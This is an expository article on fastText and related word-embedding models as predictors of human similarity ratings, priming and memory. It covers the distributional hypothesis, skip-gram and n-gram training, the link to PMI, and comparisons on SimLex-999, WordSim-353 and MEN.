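# Word embeddings such as fastText as models of human semantic similarity

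## Word vectors and the judgments they are tested against

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers, often 300 for each word, from a large body of text (a corpus), and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Engineers use word vectors in search, translation and other language software. Psychologists use them because the closeness of two words' vectors predicts, with very uneven success, how similar people find the words, whether they associate them, and how quickly they recognise one after the other. fastText, which researchers at Facebook released in 2016, is a common source of ready-made vectors for this work. It gives each word a static vector, which stays the same in every sentence.

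### The distributional hypothesis

All these vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Textbooks credit it to two linguists of the 1950s, the American Zellig Harris and the Briton J.R. Firth. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) reread their writings and found two rather different theories. Harris gave the example that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in nearly the same environments, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some. A linguist could use that overlap to work out which words mean nearly the same thing. Harris wanted linguistics to need only the record of language in use.

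Firth wrote the line that hundreds of papers now quote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", but he started from the "context of situation", which included people, objects and actions as well as words. Vectors learned from text alone are closer to Harris's approach, since the program uses only a word's neighbours. Harris also knew that shared surroundings can mislead. For example, a person can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after meeting someone from Poland.

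The counts in the table below are invented. Each cell shows how many times the word on the left appeared within a few words of the word at the top.

| | road | wheel | tank | fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| bicycle | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| petrol | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each row is already a word vector, with four numbers instead of 300. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

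cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

For car and bicycle, the numerator is 6×4 + 6×3 + 3×0 + 0×0 = 42. The car vector has length √(36 + 36 + 9) = 9 and the bicycle vector has length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the cosine is 42/45, or .93. The same calculation gives .67 for car and petrol and .09 for car and banana. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Dividing by the lengths stops a word from looking different merely because it is more frequent.

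The table doesn't record whether "car" and "bicycle" ever appear together. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) say in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective* that psychologists often miss this point. In their toy table, "physician" and "doctor" never occur near each other, yet their rows have a cosine of .995 because both words appear near "patient", "hospital" and "medicine". Real models also adjust the raw counts. "The" appears near "dog" more often than "bark" does, but it appears near almost every word, so a common weighting compares each count with the count expected by chance given the two words' frequencies.

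### How the idea entered psychology

Psychologists had placed words in a space of meaning since the 1950s, but they had to choose the axes themselves and ask people to rate every word on each one. On a size axis, for example, mouse would be near one end and mountain near the other. *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence* (Lund and Burgess, 1996) used text instead of human ratings. Its model, HAL (hyperspace analogue to language), moved a ten-word window through 160 million words from Usenet, an early internet discussion network. Whenever two words appeared in the window together, the program added to their count, and it added more the closer together they were.

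The nearest neighbours of cardboard in the resulting space included plastic, rubber and glass. Road and street had very similar vectors, although the two words seldom appear together. Lund and Burgess measured straight-line distance instead of cosine, but they first scaled all vectors to the same length, which makes the two measures rank word pairs in the same order. They also compared the distances with people's response times to words that followed related or unrelated words. The correlations were about as strong as the .31 that an earlier experimenter had found between human similarity estimates and the same kind of response-time effect.

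*A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) tries to explain how children learn so many words. A typical American seventh grader, about twelve years old, learns 10 to 15 new words a day. Teaching accounts for less than one of them, and she already knows most of the words she hears in speech, so the rest must come from reading. But she reads only about 50 paragraphs a day, and vocabulary tests before and after reading show a gain of roughly one word per 20 paragraphs, which accounts for only two or three words a day.

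Their answer was that most of the learning is indirect, because reading a paragraph also improves a reader's grasp of words that it does not contain. To test this they built Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA). It starts from a table that counts 60,768 words across 30,473 passages from an encyclopedia for young students, 4.6 million words of text in all. After the counts are weighted, singular value decomposition replaces the thousands of columns with about 300 new ones, which reproduce the table as closely as that number of columns can. With so few columns, the program has to use indirect links between words. For example, "gears" and "brakes" may never share a passage, but both occur with "cars", so their rows become more similar in the smaller table.

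On 80 four-choice synonym questions from a test of English for foreign students, the model chose the option with the highest cosine and got 64.4% correct. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. Without dimension reduction, the model's score, corrected for guessing, fell from 52.5% to 16%. Landauer and Dumais then estimated that reading one more paragraph would add about 0.05 words to a seventh grader's vocabulary from the words in the paragraph and 0.15 from words not in it, or ten words a day at about 50 paragraphs a day. This is strikingly close to the rate at which children learn words, but the estimate depends on applying an equation fitted to the encyclopedia runs to the word frequencies of school reading. It also counts a word as known when the model can pick its synonym, which is only part of knowing a word.

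Later models such as word2vec (2013) learn word vectors by predicting words from their neighbours instead of building a table of word counts. fastText also learns vectors for pieces of words.

### The behaviour to be predicted

In a rating study, people score pairs of words, and what the score means depends on the instructions. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) separates similarity from relatedness. Car and bike are similar because both are vehicles with wheels that carry people. Car and petrol are related because cars need petrol, but they are not similar. Raters for WordSim-353, an older and widely used dataset, scored "similarity" on a scale from totally unrelated to very closely related, and they put coffee and cup above car and train. For the 999 pairs in SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues first showed raters examples such as car and tyre, which are related but not similar,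 and then had them score similarity on a slider from 0 to 6.

Similarity and association overlap a good deal. Among word pairs that people associate, Hill and colleagues found a correlation of .65 between strength of association and a similarity measure from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. A cosine is a single number, so it cannot measure the two separately. In the invented table, petrol and car have a cosine of .67 simply because both words appear near road and tank.

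Free association requires less reflection. The experimenter gives people a cue word, and they write down the first related word that comes to mind. The University of South Florida norms contain responses to about 5,000 cues. The strength of the link between a cue and a response is the share of people who gave that response.

Semantic priming is the faster recognition of a word when a word related in meaning has come just before it. Experimenters usually measure it with lexical decision, in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. *The (un)reliability of item-level semantic priming effects* (Heyman, Bruninx and colleagues, 2018) reports a version run with Dutch speakers. A first word (the prime) appeared in capitals for 150 milliseconds, the screen went blank for 50 milliseconds, and then the target appeared in lower case. The priming effect for *dog*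 is the average response time after an unrelated prime such as *car*, minus the average after *cat*. Over all pairs, the effect was about 15 milliseconds, and responses took a little over 600 milliseconds.

There is little doubt that semantic priming occurs on average. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) reports the effect from data on 25,163 participants in 19 languages. It is less clear how well the effect can be predicted for individual word pairs. To study this, many researchers use data from *The semantic priming project*, in which Hutchison, Balota and colleagues collected lexical decision and reading-aloud times for 1,661 targets from 768 people. Other studies predict lexical decision times for words shown without a prime, or word norms, which are average ratings of single words on a property such as concreteness.

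### Correlation, and the limit that noise sets

Researchers usually score a prediction with a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Studies of ratings mostly use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares only the order of the pairs, because there is no reason to expect a cosine of .8 to mean twice as much similarity as .4. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. For example, if the cosines and the ratings give four word pairs the same order except that the middle two are swapped, then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = .8.

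Squaring an ordinary correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between items that the predictor accounts for. A correlation of .8 explains 64% of the variance, and one of .3 explains only 9%.

How high a correlation can go depends on the human data as well as on the vectors. Reliability is the correlation of a measurement with a repeat of itself. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the participants at random into halves, correlating the two sets of averages, and scaling up to the full group with the Spearman–Brown formula: k times as many participants turn a reliability r into kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Random noise in either of two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The standard correction undoes this:

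corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Cosines computed from a fixed set of vectors are the same every time, so their reliability is 1. The highest expected correlation between a perfect predictor and the behavioural data is therefore the square root of the data's reliability, and the largest proportion of variance the predictor can be expected to explain equals that reliability.

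Response times in plain lexical decision are fairly reliable: *Simplified Chinese lexicon project*, with 29 participants, reports a reliability of .75 for standardised times. Priming effects are far less reliable. Heyman and colleagues found .04 in their own experiment and cite .08 to .35 for the Semantic Priming Project. When they reanalysed data that Tan and Yap had collected from 240 people, reliability was .70, but it fell to .28 when they drew random groups of 40.

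| Behaviour | Reliability | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision times, *Simplified Chinese lexicon project* | .75 | .87 |
| Priming, Tan and Yap, 240 people | .70 | .84 |
| Priming, Tan and Yap, groups of 40 | .28 | .53 |
| Priming, Semantic Priming Project | .08 to .35 | .28 to .59 |
| Priming, Heyman and colleagues | .04 | .20 |

Priming effects are noisy because they are calculated by subtraction. How quickly people respond to "dog" depends mostly on the word itself. Subtracting the average response time after related primes from the average after unrelated primes cancels that influence but keeps the noise in both averages. Some researchers therefore predict the response times after related primes directly and enter the times after unrelated primes as a control. Heyman and colleagues warn that a noisy control doesn't fully remove other influences. They calculate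 that, under conditions like those of their own experiment, a predictor unrelated to priming could appear significant 51% of the time.

The correction can also mislead, because it magnifies chance error along with the observed correlation. With a reliability of .04, it multiplies both by five. A corrected correlation from a small priming study is therefore close to worthless, and a near-zero correlation from such a study is weak evidence against the vectors.

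Published ceilings on how well models can predict similarity ratings tend to be too low. The ratings of any two SimLex-999 raters correlated at .67 on average, and Hill and colleagues, following the custom of their field, took this as the upper limit for models. But models have to predict the average rating, and at least 36 people rated each pair of words. If their disagreements are random, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of that average at about .99. A model that scores above .67 matches the average rating better than one rater typically matches another, but it may still be far below the real limit.

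### A measuring tool or a theory

Researchers want these correlations for two purposes. If cosines follow human ratings, an experimenter who needs several hundred equally related word pairs can compute cosines instead of paying raters. Researchers also use the correlations to support the proposal that people's knowledge of word meanings is organised like a space of word vectors, and that people acquire it in a similar way from the language they encounter.

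Landauer and Dumais interpreted their result in two ways. The conservative interpretation is that it shows that statistics of word usage contain much of the knowledge a vocabulary test measures. They also proposed, more radically, that reducing experience to fewer dimensions is a basic mechanism of human learning. They supposed that the brain does something with roughly the same effect as singular value decomposition, not that it performs the decomposition itself.

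The computational linguist Magnus Sahlgren holds that such models capture "the meanings that are in the text", not those in people's heads. Günther and colleagues reply that the models are psychological theories, good or bad, because they embody a claim about how people learn meanings, which experiments can refute. They concede that success in predicting behaviour supports a model as a description of what the mind computes, but is much weaker evidence of how the mind computes it.

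The right corpus depends on what the model is for. Landauer and Dumais estimated that a seventh grader has read about 3.8 million words and heard about 50 million. Their encyclopedia sample is close to the amount read, while HAL's 160 million words are about three times the amount read and heard combined. Someone who only wants good cosines may well prefer still more text. But Günther and colleagues point out that for a theory of how people learn, the corpus should resemble a person's experience of language in both composition and size.

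## How fastText turns text into vectors

fastText begins with arbitrary numbers for every word and moves through the corpus one word at a time. At each word it changes the numbers slightly, so that they predict the neighbouring words a little better. This training method, skip-gram, comes from word2vec, the work of Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

Suppose fastText is training on the sentence "she rode her bicycle down the road to town" and has reached *bicycle*, the target word. The words within a certain distance on either side (the window) are its context words. With a window of three words, they are *she*, *rode*, *her*, *down*, *the* and *road*. fastText picks a window size between one and five at random for each target word, so it trains on close neighbours more often than distant ones.

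Very frequent words such as "the" would dominate this process. To prevent this, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, skip each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a small threshold. With fastText's threshold of 0.0001, this rule skips 90% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text and never skips words rarer than one in 10,000.

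Each word has two vectors: u for its role as a target and v for its role as a context word. The score of a target w with a context word c is their dot product:

s(w, c) = u_w · v_c = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₃₀₀v₃₀₀

The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score s into a probability that the pair occurs in the corpus. A score of 0 gives .5 and a score of 2 gives .88.

A model could instead predict which word, out of the whole vocabulary, appears beside the target. That would take a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step, often between 100,000 and 10 million of them. Negative sampling sets an easier task, which is to tell the real context word from a few random ones. For each real pair, fastText draws five random words, the negatives, with probability proportional to the square root of their frequency. Training then tries to reduce this loss:

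loss = log(1 + e^(−s(w, c))) + Σ log(1 + e^(s(w, n)))

The sum runs over the five negatives n. The loss is small when the real context word has a high score and the random words have low ones. Goldberg and Levy (2014) reconstructed the reasoning behind the formula in *word2vec Explained* because the original papers explain it only briefly.

After each pair, the program moves the vectors a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (2014) derives the updates from the slope of the loss. With step size η, the target vector changes like this:

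new u_w = u_w + η × [(1 − σ(s(w, c))) × v_c − Σ σ(s(w, n)) × v_n]

So the target's vector moves towards the vector of the real context word and away from those of the random words, and it moves further when the prediction was worse. The context vectors change by the same rule, with the roles of u and v swapped.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows the size of these steps. The vector for *bicycle* is u = (1, 0), the vector for the real context word *road* is v = (0.5, 1), and the vector for *fruit*, the only negative, is v = (1, −1). The scores are 0.5 for road and 1 for fruit, when road should score higher. With a step size of 0.05, the vector for bicycle moves to about (0.97, 0.06). The score for road rises to 0.54 and the score for fruit falls to 0.92, even before the context vectors change. Training repeats these steps for every pair in the corpus, usually in several passes,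 while the step size shrinks steadily towards zero.

Training moves the vectors for *car* and *bicycle* towards the context vectors of *road* and *wheel*, so the two should end up close to each other even though the procedure never compares them directly. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, find this intuitive but know of no formal proof that it must happen. After training, researchers usually discard the v vectors and compute cosines between the u vectors.

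### Vectors for pieces of words

Plain skip-gram treats *bicycle* and *bicycles* as unrelated words and learns a vector for each from its own occurrences. This matters more in languages with many word forms than in English. Most French and Spanish verbs have more than forty forms, and Finnish nouns have fifteen cases. Many of these forms are rare even in a large corpus.

Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, built the model that became fastText to deal with this. The program puts a marker at each end of a word and lists every run of three to six characters, markers included. These runs are the word's n-grams. It then adds the whole word to the list. Their example is *where*:

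| Length | Pieces of *where* |
|---|---|
| 3 | `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere`, `re>` |
| 4 | `<whe`, `wher`, `here`, `ere>` |
| 5 | `<wher`, `where`, `here>` |
| 6 | `<where`, `where>` |
| Whole word | `<where>` |

Each of the 15 pieces has a vector z, and the word's vector is their sum. The score becomes

s(w, c) = Σ z_g · v_c

where g runs over the pieces of w. The context word c still has a single vector of its own, and the loss is the same as before. The markers keep the word *her*, which is `<her>`, separate from the letters `her` in the middle of *where*.

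Since the score is a sum, each update changes all 15 pieces by the same amount. An occurrence of *where* therefore also changes the vector for `her`, which very slightly changes the vectors of *mother* and *there*. A large corpus contains an enormous number of different n-grams, so the program hashes them into two million slots. Two n-grams in the same slot share a vector, even if they have nothing in common.

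Later descriptions of fastText combine the pieces differently. Some divide the sum by the number of pieces, which changes the vector's length but not its cosine with other vectors. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (Mikolov, Grave and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that does affect the cosine by adding the whole-word vector to the average of the n-gram vectors. This gives the whole word as much weight as all its n-grams together, instead of one part in 15 for a word like *where*.

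### What the pieces add

Bojanowski and colleagues trained fastText and plain skip-gram on the same Wikipedia text and compared the cosines between word vectors with human ratings of word pairs. The table gives the Spearman correlations. Some test words did not occur in the training text. Plain skip-gram has no vectors for these words, so the researchers used vectors of zeros. One column shows fastText with the same zero vectors, and the last column shows it with vectors built from the missing words' n-grams.

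| Language and dataset | Skip-gram | fastText, zeros for unseen words | fastText, all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, WordSim-353 | .51 | .54 | .55 |
| German, Gur350 | .61 | .64 | .70 |
| German, Gur65 | .78 | .81 | .81 |
| German, ZG222 | .35 | .41 | .44 |
| English, Rare Words | .43 | .46 | .47 |
| English, WordSim-353 | .72 | .71 | .71 |
| Spanish, WordSim-353 | .57 | .58 | .59 |
| French, RG65 | .70 | .75 | .75 |
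| Romanian, WordSim-353 | .48 | .51 | .54 |
| Russian, HJ | .59 | .60 | .66 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the n-grams helped mostly by providing vectors for words missing from the corpus. On the German Gur350 pairs, six of the nine points of improvement came from those vectors and three from better vectors for words in the corpus. In Russian, six of the seven points came from vectors for missing words. A researcher who dropped the pairs with missing words would probably have seen much less difference between the models.

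The n-grams brought no improvement on the English WordSim-353 pairs. Bojanowski and colleagues explain that these are common words, for which skip-gram already learns good vectors. Most experiments on English also use common words, so the n-grams that distinguish fastText may make little difference in those experiments.

The n-grams help more when text is scarce. On the Rare Words dataset, fastText reached .45 after training on 1% of English Wikipedia, while word2vec's other training method, CBOW, reached .43 with all of it. On the German dataset Gur350, fastText reached .66 with 5% of German Wikipedia, while CBOW reached .62 with the full text. This makes fastText useful for training a model on an amount of language that a person might plausibly encounter.

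The most influential n-grams are often morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. Bojanowski and colleagues removed one n-gram at a time from a word's sum and measured how much the vector's direction changed. The most influential n-grams included *auto* and *fahrer* for the German *Autofahrer* (car driver), and *kind* and *ness* for *kindness*. But fastText uses no information about morphemes, and the most influential n-gram for *anarchy* was *chy*, which is not a morpheme.

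### Letters that look like meaning

Shared n-grams can also give similar vectors to words that have only their spelling in common. Bojanowski and colleagues saw signs of this in analogy questions, which ask for the missing word in "Paris is to France as Berlin is to …". The program subtracts the vector for Paris from the vector for France, adds the vector for Berlin, and answers with the nearest word. N-grams raised accuracy on grammatical analogies, such as quick and quickly, from 52.8% to 77.8% in Czech and from 44.5% to 56.4% in German. But on analogies of meaning, accuracy in German fell from 66.5% to 62.3%.

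Short n-grams seem to be the main cause of fastText's weaker results on meaning analogies. In German, a version of fastText that used only six-letter n-grams got 65% of these analogies right, close to plain skip-gram's score. *Parsimonious Morpheme Segmentation with an Application to Enriching Word Embeddings* (2019) also found fastText worse than skip-gram at such analogies. It attributes this to the large number of indiscriminate n-grams, because a model that used likely morphemes instead did about as well as skip-gram.

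fastText's *Word vectors for 157 languages* page lists ten nearest neighbours for *hello*. Six are *hello* with a different spelling or a stray punctuation mark, such as "hellow", "hullo" and "hellooo". The other four are stretched versions of *hey* and *hi*. Spelling may not be the only reason these words are neighbours, since people use "hellooo" in much the same places as "hello". But a psychologist would learn little from this list about which greetings people find similar.

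Spelling is a confound in psychological experiments because people respond to it too. Reading one word may change how someone recognises another simply because the two look alike. If a fastText cosine predicts that response, part of its accuracy could come from shared spelling. But it would be wrong to remove everything that spelling and cosine share, because words like *teach* and *teacher* are alike in both form and meaning.

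The problem is most serious for invented words, whose vectors are built only from n-grams. In *False memories from nowhere*, Gatti, Petilli and colleagues (2025) had 63 Italian speakers memorise lists of 12 invented words and then say which words in a new set they had seen. People wrongly recognised 20% of the new words whose fastText vectors were closest to the memorised list, and 9% of those whose vectors were farthest from it. Gatti and colleagues controlled for spelling with a measure based on edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. This measure correlated only .28 with the fastText cosines for the new words.

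Edit distance improved the statistical model of the errors by 22.3 points of AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors. Adding the cosines improved it by a further 6 points, so the vectors probably carry information that edit distance does not. It is less clear whether that information is about meaning, because the vectors may also capture similarities in spelling that edit distance misses. The fastText vectors were built from five-letter sequences, and two strings can share such a sequence but still need many edits to match.

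Invented words may already be in fastText's vocabulary. Gatti and Günther (2026), in *Zero-shot pseudowords memorability via representational content analysis*, took 2,100 strings from an earlier memory experiment and found 860 of them in the vocabulary of fastText's English Wikipedia vectors. They repeated their analysis without those strings and got similar results.

The same problem arises with real words. In *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, Orzechowska and Baayen (2026) show that word vectors predict the size of the consonant cluster at the start of a Polish word, as well as its case, number and tense, far better than guessing the most common category. They argue that form and meaning are much less independent than linguists have assumed. Results from fastText alone would be weak evidence for this, because fastText builds a word's vector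 partly from its letters, including those in the cluster. Their word2vec results therefore matter, because word2vec treats each word as an indivisible symbol.

### The models that share the name

Most psychologists download pre-trained vectors, and the developers have published several sets. The oldest is fastText's *Wiki word vectors*, which covers 294 languages and uses the skip-gram model described above. The later sets use CBOW (continuous bag of words), which turns the prediction round. It averages the vectors of the context words and uses the average to predict the word in the middle:

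s(w, C) = (1/|C|) × Σ u_c · v_w

Here C is the set of context words and c is each word in it. The loss again compares the real word with random negatives. A plain average ignores word order, so before averaging, the newer models multiply each context vector, number by number, by a learned vector for its position. The word just before the target can then count differently from the word three places after it.

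| Release | Training text | Method | Letter n-grams | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 294 languages | Wikipedia | Skip-gram, 5 negatives | 3 to 6 letters | Words that occur at least 5 times |
| 157 languages | Wikipedia and Common Crawl | CBOW, 10 negatives | 5 letters | From the crawl: 19.8 million words in German, 1.9 million in Hindi |
| English, Wikipedia and news | 16 billion words | CBOW, 10 negatives | One file with, one without | 1 million words |
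| English, Common Crawl | 600 billion words | CBOW, 10 negatives | One file with, one without | 2 million words |

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies a large part of the web and publishes the result. For *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) took its May 2017 crawl, identified the language of each line, and removed duplicate lines, which made up 37% of the data. The crawl gave them 65.6 billion words of German, compared with 1.4 billion from Wikipedia, and 1.9 billion words of Hindi, compared with 40 million from Wikipedia.

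Grave and colleagues tested their choices on analogy questions. Average accuracy over ten languages rose from 50.9% to 55.5% when they replaced skip-gram with CBOW, and later from 58.8% to 66.7% when they added the crawl. The crawl raised accuracy in Hindi from 16.1% to 32.1% but lowered it slightly in German. They did not test the vectors against human similarity ratings, so the newer vectors may not fit people's judgments better than the old Wikipedia ones.

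fastText's *English word vectors* page offers the four files in the last two rows of the table. The widely used file `crawl-300d-2M.vec` contains two million word vectors trained without subword information (n-grams), so it is in effect an improved word2vec. It cannot supply a vector for an unseen word, and shared spelling does not directly affect the cosines between its vectors. A separate file with "subword" in its name contains the version trained with n-grams.

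fastText's text files contain only a list of finished word vectors. To build vectors for new words, such as misspelt or invented ones, a researcher needs the binary file, which also stores the n-grams. The vectors in a text file can still reflect spelling, because n-grams can contribute to them before they are saved.

"fastText" in a paper's methods section can refer to different models. Gatti, Crepaldi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship between Reading Abilities and Word Properties*, describe an Italian skip-gram model trained on Wikipedia, with n-grams of three to six letters. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* also uses an Italian fastText model, but it is a CBOW model with five-letter n-grams, trained on Common Crawl as well as Wikipedia. *Valence without meaning* uses the released English vectors for two million words, with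 subword information. *Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory* calls its model word2vec but takes its vectors from the fastText library.

Two studies that use different fastText models can disagree because of the training text, the context window or the character n-grams, even if people behaved identically in both. Anyone comparing the studies later needs at least the name of the vector file each one used. Some psychologists also train their own fastText models, for example on film and television subtitles.

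### Prediction and counting

GloVe, which a Stanford group published in 2014, combines features of the prediction models and the older count models. It adjusts vectors step by step, as word2vec does, but starts from counts of how often words occur together across the whole corpus. *Learning Robust Visual-semantic Mapping for Zero-shot Learning* (2021) describes the goal of training as matching the dot product of two word vectors to the logarithm of the probability that the words occur together.

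Letter n-grams can be used in models other than fastText. *Incorporating Subword Information into Matrix Factorization Word Embeddings* (2018) adds them to LexVec, which makes word vectors by compressing a table of word associations.

The chance-based weighting that count models usually apply to their raw counts is called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log [#(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c))]

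Here #(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each word, and |D| is the total number of pairs. In the invented table of the previous section, *car* occurs six times near *road* and six times near *wheel*. The table has 37 pairs, and the word totals are 15 for *car*, 14 for *road* and 9 for *wheel*. Using natural logarithms, the PMI of *car* and *wheel* is log(6 × 37/(15 × 9)) = .50, while that of *car* and *road* is only .06, because *road* occurs more often than *wheel* in the table as a whole.

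Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, so researchers often replace all negative values with zero, which gives positive PMI. With these weights, the cosine of car and bicycle in the invented table falls only from .93 to .86, but that of car and petrol falls from .67 to .12. The weighting removes most of the closeness that came from sharing frequent neighbours. Real corpora rarely separate similar words from merely related ones this clearly.

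Levy and Goldberg discovered that skip-gram with negative sampling is closely tied to PMI. Suppose that training draws k negatives for every real pair. A target w and a context word c then meet #(w, c) times as a real pair, and about k × #(w) × #(c)/|D| times as a false one. Each real meeting raises their score s in proportion to 1 − σ(s), and each false meeting lowers it in proportion to σ(s). The score settles where the two effects balance:

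#(w, c) × (1 − σ(s)) = k × #(w) × #(c)/|D| × σ(s)

Since σ(s)/(1 − σ(s)) equals e^s, this gives

s = PMI(w, c) − log k

At its optimum, skip-gram produces vectors whose dot products reproduce a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, all lowered by the same constant. The vectors are therefore a compressed form of the co-occurrence counts, although skip-gram never builds a table of those counts.

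The result is exact only if the vectors have enough numbers for training to set every score independently. The usual 300 numbers per word are too few, so training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones, whereas singular value decomposition, the method behind LSA, gives every cell of the table equal weight. The proof also assumes that the program draws negatives in proportion to their frequency. fastText draws them in proportion to the square root of their frequency, which changes the chance level in the formula, but the argument still holds.

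In principle, the n-grams don't change the optimum either, because the whole-word vector can take any value and so can cancel whatever they contribute. In practice, a rare word's whole-word vector gets few updates during training, so the word's final vector still depends mostly on its n-grams.

Levy and Goldberg also compared the methods on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. On WordSim-353, the best skip-gram model correlated .666 with human ratings, the best table of positive PMI values .687, and the best compressed table .691. On MEN, a larger set of rated word pairs, the correlations were .716, .721 and .735, in the same order. They consider these differences too small to matter. Skip-gram did much better on grammatical analogies, with 62.7% correct against 46.6% for the best PMI table, perhaps because it gives more weight to pairs of words that often occur together.

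Some published comparisons show larger gaps between models, but they often change several things at once. For vectors trained on Common Crawl, Mikolov, Grave and colleagues report correlations with the Rare Words ratings of .58 for fastText and .52 for GloVe. The two crawls were comparable but not identical, and the fastText vectors also benefited from position weights and the removal of duplicate sentences.

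Skip-gram learns from its prediction errors, as people do according to many psychological theories. The link with PMI weakens the argument that skip-gram's success in predicting human ratings supports those theories, because a suitably weighted table of counts predicts the ratings just as well. Evidence that people learn word meanings by prediction would have to come from the course of learning, where the two methods differ. Skip-gram changes its vectors after every word, while a count model in the style of LSA needs the whole table of counts before compressing it.

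## Predicting ratings of similarity and relatedness

How well cosines predict people's ratings depends heavily on what the raters had to judge. For vectors trained by the same method, the best correlations run from about .80 on one popular set of word pairs to about .45 on another. Researchers mostly use three sets, WordSim-353, MEN and SimLex-999, which differ considerably in how their pairs were chosen and how their raters were instructed.

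### Three sets of ratings

Between 13 and 16 people scored each word pair in WordSim-353 from 0 to 10. The instructions did not clearly distinguish similarity from relatedness, and they required raters to count opposites as similar because opposites belong to the same domain. Hill and colleagues calculate that the scores of two raters correlate at .61 on average.

The raters for MEN were instructed to judge relatedness. Raters compared each pair with 50 others, and a pair's score is the number of times they chose it as the more related of the two. This design doesn't allow the usual calculation of agreement between raters. Two of MEN's creators each rated the whole set, and their scores correlated at .68, but ordinary raters would probably agree less. Most of MEN's words are concrete because they come from a bank of images.

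For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues took 900 pairs from the South Florida free association norms, where one word in each pair had brought the other to somebody's mind. They made the other 99 pairs by recombining the same words at random. The set has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, with concrete and abstract words in each group. Five hundred Americans recruited online each rated 119 pairs. At intervals they also had to pick the most similar of three associated pairs, such as bread-butter, bread-toast and stale-bread, to show that they still understood the task.

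The average correlation between two SimLex-999 raters, .67, is slightly higher than for WordSim-353. But Hill and colleagues had first excluded 99 raters, at least 93 of them for agreeing too little with the others, which raised the average.

The instructions alone can change the ratings a good deal. Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, and the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. An earlier team had divided WordSim-353 into a "similar" and a "related" subset, with unrelated pairs in both. The old and new ratings correlated at .73 on the similar subset but only .38 on the related one.

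SimLex-999 is harder for word vectors because many of its pairs are strongly associated but not similar. *Leave* and *enter* rank 89th of the 999 pairs for strength of association and 841st for similarity. *Smart* and *dumb* have a similarity rating of 0.6 out of 10. In WordSim-353, associated pairs do not get low ratings, so a model that detected only association could still do well. The models Hill and colleagues tested had correlations between .10 and .41 with the SimLex-999 ratings, and they did even worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs.

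### Counting and prediction on the same ratings

Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert (2017), in *Explaining human performance in psycholinguistic tasks with models of semantic similarity*, compared a count model with the two word2vec methods, CBOW and skip-gram. Their count model was an uncompressed table of co-occurrences among the 300,000 most frequent words, weighted by positive PMI. They trained each type of model on about 2 billion words of web pages, on 385 million words of film and television subtitles, and on the two combined.

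The window ranged from one to ten words on either side of the target. Each CBOW and skip-gram vector had 50, 100, 200, 300 or 500 numbers. In all, there were 30 count models, 150 CBOW models and 150 skip-gram models. Mandera and colleagues had also meant to include LSA, but its table of words and documents was too large for the computer's memory, and a workaround produced poor vectors.

The models were tested on ratings, response times, word associations and a vocabulary test. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the ratings. "Average" is the mean over all models of a type, and "best" is the highest score among them.

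| Ratings | Model | Average | Best | Settings of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similar | Count | .43 | .72 | Subtitles, window 1 |
| | CBOW | .76 | .80 | Subtitles, window 6, 200 numbers |
| | Skip-gram | .70 | .78 | Both corpora, window 1, 100 numbers |
| WordSim-353, related | Count | .35 | .55 | Web, window 1 |
| | CBOW | .66 | .72 | Web, window 9, 200 numbers |
| | Skip-gram | .59 | .67 | Subtitles, window 7, 200 numbers |
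| SimLex-999 | Count | .10 | .31 | Web, window 1 |
| | CBOW | .35 | .45 | Web, window 2, 500 numbers |
| | Skip-gram | .27 | .42 | Web, window 1, 500 numbers |

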